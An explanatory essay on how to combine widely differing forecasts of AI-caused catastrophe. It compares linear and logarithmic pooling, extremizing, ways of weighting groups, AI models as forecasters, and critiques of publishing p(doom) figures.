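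Nobody has observed anything that rules out an AI catastrophe, and tiny estimates may reflect how the question was asked. The public's median estimate for AI-caused extinction was 2% in one answer format and 1 in 30 million in another. If the sceptics' estimate fell by the same amount, the linear pool would fall only from 11% to 10%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 6.7% to 0.009%, a factor of about 730.

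The linear pool has the opposite weakness. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The linear pool gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket an excellent investment. The logarithmic pool gives about 1 in 20 million, and the median gives 1 in 100 million.

A more extreme probability sometimes reflects more knowledge. Another reader simulated experts who watched the same process but stopped watching at different times. Those who watched for longer usually gave more extreme forecasts, and the logarithmic pool beat the linear one. But extremeness is a poor guide to knowledge when the starting probability is already tiny. Anyone can say that a particular lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, while someone who says 10% is either badly mistaken or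 knows something about the draw. Similarly, the sceptics' 0.12% could reflect strong evidence of safety, or just a low starting point that nothing has changed.

### Why no formula has every good property

Statisticians have looked for a formula that meets a few reasonable conditions. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the results, and Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, explain why they are discouraging. Once there are at least three possible outcomes, no formula can meet all of these conditions:

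- The combined probability of an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event.
- People get the same result whether they update on new evidence before or after combining their estimates.
- No single person's opinion always decides the result.

The linear pool fails the condition about updating because its result depends on whether the groups update before or after their estimates are averaged. Suppose news arrives that is four times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. If each group updates first, the concerned group moves from 20% to 50% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.48%, and their average is 25.2%. If the estimates are averaged first, updating moves the average from 10.06% to 30.9%. The logarithmic pool gives 6.5% in either order. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain technical conditions,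 only logarithmic pools always give the same result in either order when everyone receives the same evidence and agrees on its strength.

A group that averages its members' probabilities can lose money with certainty. Russell and colleagues describe a company board that disagrees about two factories. Half the board gives the first factory a two-thirds chance of success and the second a one-third chance, and the other half believes the reverse. Everyone considers the outcomes independent. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves put the chance of this at 5/9, so the board accepts.

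The first factory then fails, so the first bet will pay only if the second factory succeeds. The board's average probability for that is still one half. The broker now offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the second factory fails, and the board accepts. The board has now paid $38,000 in total and will get back $37,000 whether the second factory succeeds or fails. The broker had a matching bet ready in case the first factory succeeded.

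Supporters of the linear pool can reply that the news should also change the weights. In the AI example, the concerned group thought the news 1.6 times as likely as the sceptics did. If exactly one group is right, the news should raise the concerned group's weight from 50% to about 61%. The weighted average of the updated estimates is then 30.9%, the same as when the outsider averages before updating, so the inconsistency comes from keeping the weights fixed.

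The logarithmic pool fails the condition that the result should depend only on the probabilities given to the event in question. Suppose the concerned group's 20% consists of 19% for an AI takeover and 1% for people misusing AI, and the sceptics' 0.12% consists of 0.02% for takeover and 0.10% for misuse. If an outsider pools the probabilities of takeover, misuse and no catastrophe, and rescales them to add up to 100%, the total for catastrophe is 1.0%. If the outsider pools only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", it is 1.7%. Splitting catastrophe into two causes therefore lowers the estimate by about 40%, even though neither group has changed its mind. The linear pool gives 10.06% both times.

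The logarithmic pool can change a total that everyone agrees on. If one group gives takeover 9% and misuse 1%, and the other gives them 1% and 9%, both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Pooling the three outcomes (takeover, misuse and no catastrophe) reduces it to 6.25%.

Toby Ord describes a card game that shows a limit of every formula. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to Ann, Ben and Carl, and the highest card wins. Ann and Ben each look at their own card and say that Carl has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this if they had the king, so Carl must have it and is certain to win. A formula given only the two 50% estimates cannot establish this, because the answer depends on how Ann and Ben arrived at them.

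### Evidence from real forecasts

The best evidence for extremizing comes from forecasting tournaments about world politics. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula extremizes the logarithmic pool by an amount that a single parameter controls, and it beat several widely used methods. Even without extremizing, the logarithmic pool was more accurate than the mean or the median.

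*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains why combined forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One cause is random error near the ends of the scale. Someone who should say 1% can be too low by at most one point but too high by 99, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem, and arguably neither does the average of log odds, which the logarithmic pool uses. The other cause affects all three methods. Each forecaster knows that they are missing some information and so stays closer to 50%, but the group as a whole is missing less than any one member.

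Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, drew on the tournament results to recommend the geometric mean of odds as the default. He also liked that it gives the same answer whether people update before or after pooling. He regarded its sensitivity to small probabilities as a strength, since an expert who says 1 in 10,000 is making a different claim from one who says 1 in 1,000. He was less sure about extremizing, because researchers might have chosen an exponent that happened to fit the questions they had.

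A reader then tested the formulas on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. With equal weights, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.138 for the mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the formula, and reduced the geometric mean's score to 0.116.

The results for extremizing were mixed. Raising the odds to a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score but did worse on a score that punishes confident mistakes more heavily. A power of 1.5 did best when Sevilla tried it on recent questions. The reader replied that some power will always help in hindsight unless the forecasts were already perfectly calibrated. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and have been much less so since, so a power that suited the old questions could be too high for new ones. When the reader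 chose the power each time from the previous 100 questions, extremizing gave almost no advantage on the last 200 or so questions. Sevilla later came to favour extremizing more because of a mathematical result that supports it when each extra forecast adds less information than the one before.

Underconfidence could also explain some of the geometric mean's success. The geometric mean usually gives more extreme results than an ordinary average, so it would do well on any set of questions where forecasters were too cautious. Sevilla checked this by giving each formula the power that worked best for it. The two formulas then tied on the Brier score, and the geometric mean kept a small lead on the score that penalises confident mistakes. The evidence slightly favours the geometric mean for questions like those on Metaculus.

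Ord objected that accuracy scores may be the wrong test for someone who has to make a decision. Suppose one option is worth 10 and another is worth 500 if it succeeds. One expert gives the second option a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%. The linear pool is about 5%, so the second option is worth 25 and is the better choice. The logarithmic pool is about 1%, so the second option is worth 5, less than the first. Ord thought the linear pool was clearly better here, because a one-in-two chance that the optimistic expert is right is enough to justify the gamble.

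Ord also gave a case where the linear pool does badly. If the same two experts are estimating the yearly chance that an institution will collapse, their figures imply expected lifetimes of about 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. But the linear pool gives a yearly risk of 5%, which implies only 20 years, and the logarithmic pool implies about 100. Ord's solution is to work out the consequences of each estimate separately and then average the consequences. A government could do this for AI by calculating the expected number of lives a safety measure would save if each group were right. That number is proportional to the probability, so averaging the two answers gives the same result as the linear pool.

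### From elections to extinction

The tournaments mostly tested the formulas on questions where they give nearly the same answer. If all the estimates are between 10% and 90%, the linear and logarithmic pools usually differ by less than three percentage points. In an older experiment on trivia questions, with estimates between 5% and 95%, the two performed about equally well. Doing best on such questions doesn't show that a formula can properly combine estimates as far apart as 20% and 0.12%.

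Extremizing is especially hard to test on rare events because it usually improves the score a little and occasionally makes it much worse. Squaring the odds of a 10% forecast that is exactly right turns it into 1.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score improves by about 0.01. If it does happen, the score gets worse by about 0.17, so extremizing is harmful on average. But in a test of ten such questions, there is a 35% chance that none of the events happens and extremizing looks like an improvement. For events with a true probability of 1%, a test of ten questions would give this misleading result about 90% of the time.

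Researchers can use past results to choose a power for geopolitical forecasts, but they have no past AI catastrophes to use. The choice greatly affects the estimate. A power of 1.5 turns the logarithmic pool's 1.7% into 0.23%, and a power of 2.5 turns it into 0.004%. Both powers come from the tests on Metaculus, where the choice of power changed the Brier score very little.

The two causes of caution that Baron and colleagues describe may also need opposite corrections when an event is rare. Random error makes an average of small probabilities too high, so the correction is to lower it. But on a question about extinction, people who know that they lack information may move towards a very low starting point, such as the rate at which species like ours have died out in the past, rather than towards 50%. If several of them have separate evidence of danger, and each has raised their estimate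 only cautiously, the combined estimate should be higher than any of theirs, but standard extremizing would lower it.

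## Weighting people and groups

The pooled estimates of 10% and 1.7% both weight the concerned participants and the sceptics equally. Equal weights are a natural choice for someone who has no idea which side to trust, but even a moderate lean towards one side changes the estimate a lot, especially with the logarithmic pool.

| Weight on the concerned group's 20% | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
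|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.06% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

Each extra ten points of weight adds about two percentage points to the linear pool and multiplies the odds in the logarithmic pool by 1.7. Across the whole table, the linear pool rises by a factor of about nine and the logarithmic pool by a factor of more than sixty.

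### One vote per person or one per group

The simplest procedure is to pool everyone and give each person one vote. A group's weight is then its share of the people, so whoever recruits the participants also sets the weights, often without meaning to. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had 11 people on each side, so each had half the votes. If the institute had recruited 33 concerned people instead of 11, they would have had three-quarters of the votes, and the linear pool would have been 15%.

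Dropout changes the weights too. The 2022 tournament began with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Perhaps 39 experts and 72 superforecasters stayed to the end, which would have lowered the experts' share from 47% to 35%. If every expert had estimated 20% and every superforecaster 0.12%, dropout alone would have cut the logarithmic pool from 1.5% to 0.8%.

A large survey can also outweigh a small one. Pooling the 44 replies to Bensinger's survey of AI safety researchers with those of the 2,778 AI authors surveyed in 2023 would give the safety researchers 1.6% of the total weight. That might happen to be the right weight, but it would depend on how many people each survey was sent to.

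Giving each group one vote avoids this problem, but then someone has to decide what counts as a group, and almost any community could find a reason to split in two. The concerned participants, for example, included AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. If those were two groups and the sceptics a third, the concerned side would have two-thirds of the weight, and the logarithmic pool would rise from 1.7% to 4.0%.

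The choice between the two procedures depends on how much information each additional member of a group adds.

### How many independent opinions a group holds

Suppose several people estimate the same risk. Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the one that all the available evidence would justify. Averaging the estimates partly cancels the errors if they are independent, but not if they come from everyone having read the same misleading essay.

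Let σ² be the variance of one person's error, and let r be the average correlation between two people's errors. The variance of the group's average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent people, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation r | What 100 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
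| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

The number can never exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.3 even a thousand people count as only 3.3.

Correlation between opinions within a group is the best argument for one vote per group. At a correlation of 0.3, a survey of 20 people counts as 3.0 independent opinions and a survey of 200 counts as 3.3, so the larger survey should get only about 10% more weight. With no correlation, it should get ten times as much, and one vote per person would be right. A small, varied group can even deserve more weight than a large, uniform one, provided that individuals in both groups are equally accurate and the two groups don't share errors. For example, ten people with a correlation of 0.05 count as 6.9 independent opinions, about twice as many as a hundred people with a correlation of 0.3.

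Errors within a research community are probably correlated, because its members learn from the same teachers and cite the same few estimates. One tournament participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had borrowed the structure of a well-known calculation by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and filled in their own numbers. If that calculation leaves out an important step, all of their estimates do too. Selection adds to the problem, because people who entered a field after being convinced by the same argument will all be wrong if that argument is wrong. Superforecasters' errors are probably correlated too, because they are a fairly small social group, often discuss forecasts with one another, and share a habit of starting from base rates.

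Measuring r is hard because the formula needs the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. Two people may agree because both are right, and separating shared knowledge from shared mistakes requires known outcomes. Researchers could calculate r from questions that have resolved, but people who make different mistakes about test scores could still make the same mistake about extinction. If we only know that r is between 0.1 and 0.5, a hundred AI researchers could be worth anywhere from about two to nine independent opinions.

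### Cooke's classical model

A more ambitious approach is to test people and give more weight to those who do well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, the classical model, in the late 1980s. Researchers first ask each expert a set of test questions, often about ten, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

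The calibration score compares those percentages with where the true values fell. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, because anyone can capture the true value by giving a wide enough range. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold get no weight, as *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) describes in its history of the method.

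Suppose Anna and Boris each answer ten test questions. Five of the true values fall in each of Anna's two middle ranges, which gives her a calibration score of about 0.55. Boris is overconfident, with three true values below his low figures, three above his high ones and two in each middle range, so his score is about 0.002. Even if Boris's narrower ranges give him three times Anna's information score, Anna gets 99% of the weight.

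*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and Goossens compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 45 studies, and Cooke's weights scored higher in 44 of them. But the comparison favored Cooke's weights, because Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the product of calibration and information, which is the quantity the weights are built from, and used the same test questions that had set the weights. A fair test would set the weights on some questions and judge them on others.

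Such a test could show a smaller benefit. With only about ten test questions, most of the weight might go to one or two experts who happened to do well on them, and their luck wouldn't carry over to new questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

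Equal votes can still reduce accuracy when a pool includes many poor forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional human forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the humans, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. Leaving out weak forecasters may therefore matter more than choosing exact weights for the good ones.

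### Test questions for an AI catastrophe

Cooke's model works best when the test questions resemble the real one. An engineer who can predict how often pumps fail can probably also make useful estimates about valves. For AI catastrophe, the closest available questions are about events that might lead up to it. The survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI analysed provides a starting list of such questions. About half of its questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered real-world effects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, loss of human control, revenue and public opinion.

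The weight each group receives would depend largely on which questions are used. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Weights based on that record would favour company leaders, who sell AI. Questions about climate technology would favour superforecasters, as they did in the tournament.

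Skill at one kind of question may also not transfer to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including the arrival of chatbots that reason in written notes, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not. Whether a catastrophe happens depends on both kinds of event, because governments and companies will have some chance to prevent it.

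One way around this would be to weight people separately for each step. Their weight on when dangerous systems will arrive could depend on how accurately they forecast benchmarks, their weight on whether those systems pursue harmful goals on how accurately they forecast safety test results, and their weight on whether people respond in time on how accurately they forecast new laws and companies' reactions to accidents. Nobody seems to have tried this for AI catastrophe. The final step would still be untested, because we have no recent event for checking who is good at judging whether a disaster that has started will go on to kill a tenth of humanity.

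Performance weights also may not change the overall estimate much, because accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. If that holds in general, giving accurate people more weight would, on average, leave the pooled risk estimate about the same. But if Cooke's method put nearly all the weight on one or two people, the estimate could be almost anything, depending on whether they happened to be sceptics.

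### Weights that need no outcomes

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. Participants state their own probability and predict what another skilled group will say, and the best predictions of the group's answer earn the highest scores. The idea is that a capable group making an honest effort will end up near the truth, so the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth yourself. Scores are available as soon as everyone has answered, even for a question about 2100. A weakness is that participants can also score well by predicting that the group will give a familiar number, such as 5%.

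In the 2022 tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction, and this was true among both experts and superforecasters. Experts in the top fifth put an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the AI specialists as a whole. Superforecasters in the top fifth put AI-caused extinction at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Someone who trusted reciprocal scores would therefore cut both groups' estimates by a factor of about four. (The top fifth of the experts can't have been more than 16 people, since only 80 took part.)

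People who do well on these scores also tend to be more accurate on short-run questions, which is some evidence for trusting the scores. But the pattern in the tournament could appear without any difference in skill. Suppose 70 people believe the risk is 1%, 30 believe it is 20%, and all of them assume that others think as they do. The median is 1%, so the 70 predict it exactly and the 30 overestimate it by 19 percentage points. The people with low estimates score better only because they are the majority. Participants who were very worried about AI did overestimate how worried the others were, which fits this explanation.

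The superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores also suggest that weighting people by these scores risks counting conformity as skill. Superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting experts' answers. They scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them had talked to each other for years. If reciprocal scores had identified people with generally better judgment, the forecasters who were more accurate on the resolved questions should also have given lower risk estimates, but they didn't. Reciprocal scoring is probably still a good way to make people take a question about 2100 seriously.

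Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" method in 2017 to find minorities who know something the majority doesn't. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, if people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most may wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, so the method picks it even though most people said yes.

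Researchers could ask AI experts whether the risk of catastrophe is above 5% and what share of their colleagues would say so. If 40% said yes and the average prediction was 25%, the "surprisingly popular" method would favour yes because more experts chose it than predicted. But nobody knows the risk the way some people know state capitals, and a belief can be surprisingly popular because outsiders haven't noticed how common it is. Suppose 10% of people believe in astrology. Believers guess that 15% do, and everyone else guesses 5%. The average guess is 6%, which is below the actual 10%, so the method would favour astrology.

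Weights could also come from asking people whom they trust. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies judges who rate experts' competence, and gives conditions under which the average rating produces the best possible weights even though no judge knows how competent anyone is. One condition is that the judges are independent. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics expected to learn most from superforecasters and the concerned participants from alignment researchers, so a vote on whom to trust would mostly repeat the original disagreement.

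A more modest method checks whether people's answers make sense. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tests whether experts who are far from the consensus also report more uncertainty, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. This test penalises confident dissenters who are right. The study also found plain mistakes. One expert, asked how AI would change a risk, seems to have overlooked the baseline figure and gave an answer three times lower than it. Another gave identical estimates for easy and hard tasks. Giving such answers less weight, or asking the expert to look again, doesn't require a view about who is right on AI.

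### AI models as a new panel

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard where four leading AI models estimate catastrophic risks every week after searching the web for evidence. The table compares the models' first published medians with those of the institute's expert panel from the spring.

| Forecast | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
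| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |

Nearly all of the difference for 2050 comes from the AI estimates. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, though subtracting medians gives only a rough guide.

Two of the models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two forecasts therefore average 6%, and because neither can be above 7.5%, neither can be much below 4.5%. Three of the forecasts were thus fairly close, while those of Anthropic's two models differed by a factor of about three or more.

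How much weight AI models deserve depends partly on how well they forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its ongoing test of forecasts about real events. For the leading system, built by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think its accuracy differed from the superforecasters', but did not show that the two were equally accurate.

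Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts dated from July 2024, and the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute had itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also pointed out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown, so the model may have mostly copied them.

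In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the copying problem across 527 sets of forecasts. On questions from prediction markets, 442 sets scored significantly worse than the market price the forecasters had seen, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. The test's own baseline models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. These models lack the research tools of the best systems, so the comparison exaggerates how much those systems need a price. The result is still worrying for forecasts of AI catastrophe, where no market offers a reliable price to start from.

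Wilson's results from December 2026 avoid the problem of old human forecasts because humans and bots answered the same questions in the same season. The gap of 0.26 points between the ten professionals and the ten best bots was far too small to be significant. The professionals had won clearly in three earlier seasons, most recently in the second quarter of 2025. The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on short-run questions.

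Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI systems match top humans on ordinary questions, but notes that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so within months. This looks like correlated error, which makes a second panel less valuable. Alexander also reports that, about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The estimate from the dashboard's models that faster AI progress would multiply the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42 depends on their skill at conditional questions.

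In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two companies' AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The systems' estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. Agreement like this may not be confirmation, because AI models may have learned the same view from much of the same public text and from searching the same web. If the correlation between the dashboard's four models were 0.8, they would count as 1.2 independent forecasters.

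The problem gets worse when one model plays several experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines panels of language models that complete the rounds of a Delphi study, which is much cheaper than recruiting specialists. Ten simulated experts with a correlation of 0.9 would count as only 1.1 independent ones. Such a panel is also hard to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that human expert groups disagree so much on these topics that even the human baseline is uncertain.

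The models' training text probably also includes some of the human estimates, so adding the models to a pool of human experts counts some opinions twice. The effect is limited for now, because raising the models' weight from 10% to 90% moves the linear pool of the experts' 2% and the models' 6% for 2050 only from 2.4% to 5.6%. Researchers could measure part of the double counting by blocking published risk estimates from the models' web searches and seeing how far the forecasts move, but they couldn't remove what the models had already learned in training.

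## Whether to report one number or several

Pooling the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% gives 10% or 1.7%, depending on the formula. A government that sees only the result can't tell how far apart the estimates were. Some critics think governments should ignore both the pooled figure and the estimates behind it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024).

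### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts. If it forbids a company to publish an AI model, it has to say why, and a made-up number is not enough. They consider three ways to justify a probability, and think all of them fail for extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers base their estimates on past accidents, and those estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers' records they choose. For AI, forecasters have tried basing estimates on animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

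Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small ones and can model how impacts become rarer as asteroids get larger. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

As for the forecaster's track record, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at calling elections may not carry over to AI, and that scores can't be used to identify people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, we would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell from their Brier scores, with 95% confidence, which one is better.

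A trillion questions is an overestimate, because most of the noise comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough, or around a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions about rare disasters that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the objection still holds.

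Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most of the estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to work on AI and partly because of the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses. This score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the upper end of their range. If they had to trust one group, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters over the AI experts. The tournament scores published a year later don't support that preference, since the two groups were about equally accurate.

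Their claim is fairly narrow. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts. They also think governments can use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where a track record is informative.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have written more about policies that don't depend on a probability. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay of the same name, reports that they want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself. In September 2025, they warned on the site AI as Normal Technology against "the false comfort of prediction" and wrote that common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs.

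A later essay of theirs, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than responses to harm that has already occurred. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and still call resilience the most neglected defence. Someone can therefore reject the probabilities and still expect rapid progress in AI.

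Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of more than 10% prompted new criticism. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, complained that such figures present hunches as statistics, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies an expertise that no field has.

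Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objected that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard in a risk calculation, and asked what could be about as bad as extinction. The objection is strong against casual statements but weaker against the 2022 tournament, which defined its outcomes in detail.

Shendruk (2026) argued in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining baseless numbers just produces "a single baseless number". This goes too far as a general rule, because taking the median made the tournament's short-run forecasts much more accurate. But pooling can't cancel an error that everyone shares, and for extinction forecasts nobody can check how much of the error is shared.

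Even an accurate figure might not help. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government with a correct p(doom) would not know from it whether to prepare for an engineered virus or a machine takeover. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to give a probability. They trace separate routes to disaster and the barriers that could block each one, and would rather know which interventions work under many different conditions.

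### Replies to the objection

A government that refuses to state a probability still implies one through its decisions. If it rejects a measure that would be worthwhile at any risk above 1%, it acts as though the risk is no higher than that. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines a similar threshold instead of predicting the risk. It considers the maximum probability that a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

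This reply is right, but it doesn't make any estimate more reliable. The government's choice implies only an upper limit, and the government may have rejected the measure for another reason, such as doubt that it would work. The reply also doesn't help an official explain a restriction to the company that has to obey it.

Uncertainty about the size of the risk is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what raises it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

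The mathematician Timothy Gowers is very unsure how worried to be, but thinks mathematicians should work on the problem. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasons that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation needs no estimate of the total risk because it assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points. If the work instead removed a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected saving would depend on how large that risk was. At 1%, it would be about 80,000 lives.

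Estimates of how much a policy would change the risk have no better foundation than p(doom), and a reader of the 2024 essay thought their foundation might be worse. Climate analysts can compare a policy with a world in which nobody tries to reduce emissions. AI has no obvious "no safety work" baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that do as they are told.

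Defenders of numbers also say that vague words hide disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word. They take the story to show how differently people interpret the same number, but it was the number that revealed the disagreement, which would have stayed hidden if Khan had simply called herself an optimist.

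According to Harford, Tetlock dealt with vague forecasts by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is no use for forecasts of extinction, but the definition and the deadline still help. A product manager at Metaculus argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities also let us track who forecasts AI progress well, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. These are good reasons to publish people's estimates, but not to pool them, since pooling hides the disagreement again.

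Rough numbers may also be good enough for ranking risks, as long as the same error affects all of them. The tournament's superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and if they exaggerated every risk by the same factor, the order would still hold. But the biases that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect are specific to AI, and if the superforecasters overestimated AI risk alone by a factor of six, the true order would be the reverse. The order also depends on the outcome, since the same superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one. Ranking is more reliable when it compares measures against the same risk. If two measures cost the same, and one removes a fifth of the risk from AI while the other removes a tenth, the first is better however likely that risk is.

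### Groups, ranges and scenarios

The simplest alternative to a pooled figure is to report each group separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for the experts, superforecasters and public on its panel. Readers can then see which groups disagree, though they still have to decide whom to believe. A group's median can make its members look more united than they are. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so at least a quarter of the specialists gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster. Publishing quartiles as well as medians would show this overlap.

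Reporting a range, or set of probabilities, means treating every value between two limits as a serious possibility without saying which is most likely. For the concerned and sceptical groups, the range would run from 0.12% to 20%. This shows the disagreement, but readers can't tell from it what to do when the low and high ends would justify different actions. The limits also depend heavily on who takes part, since one new participant with an estimate of 90% would raise the upper limit to 90%.

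In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates preferred to show how likely each level of risk is. His headline estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, but he thought averages were misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

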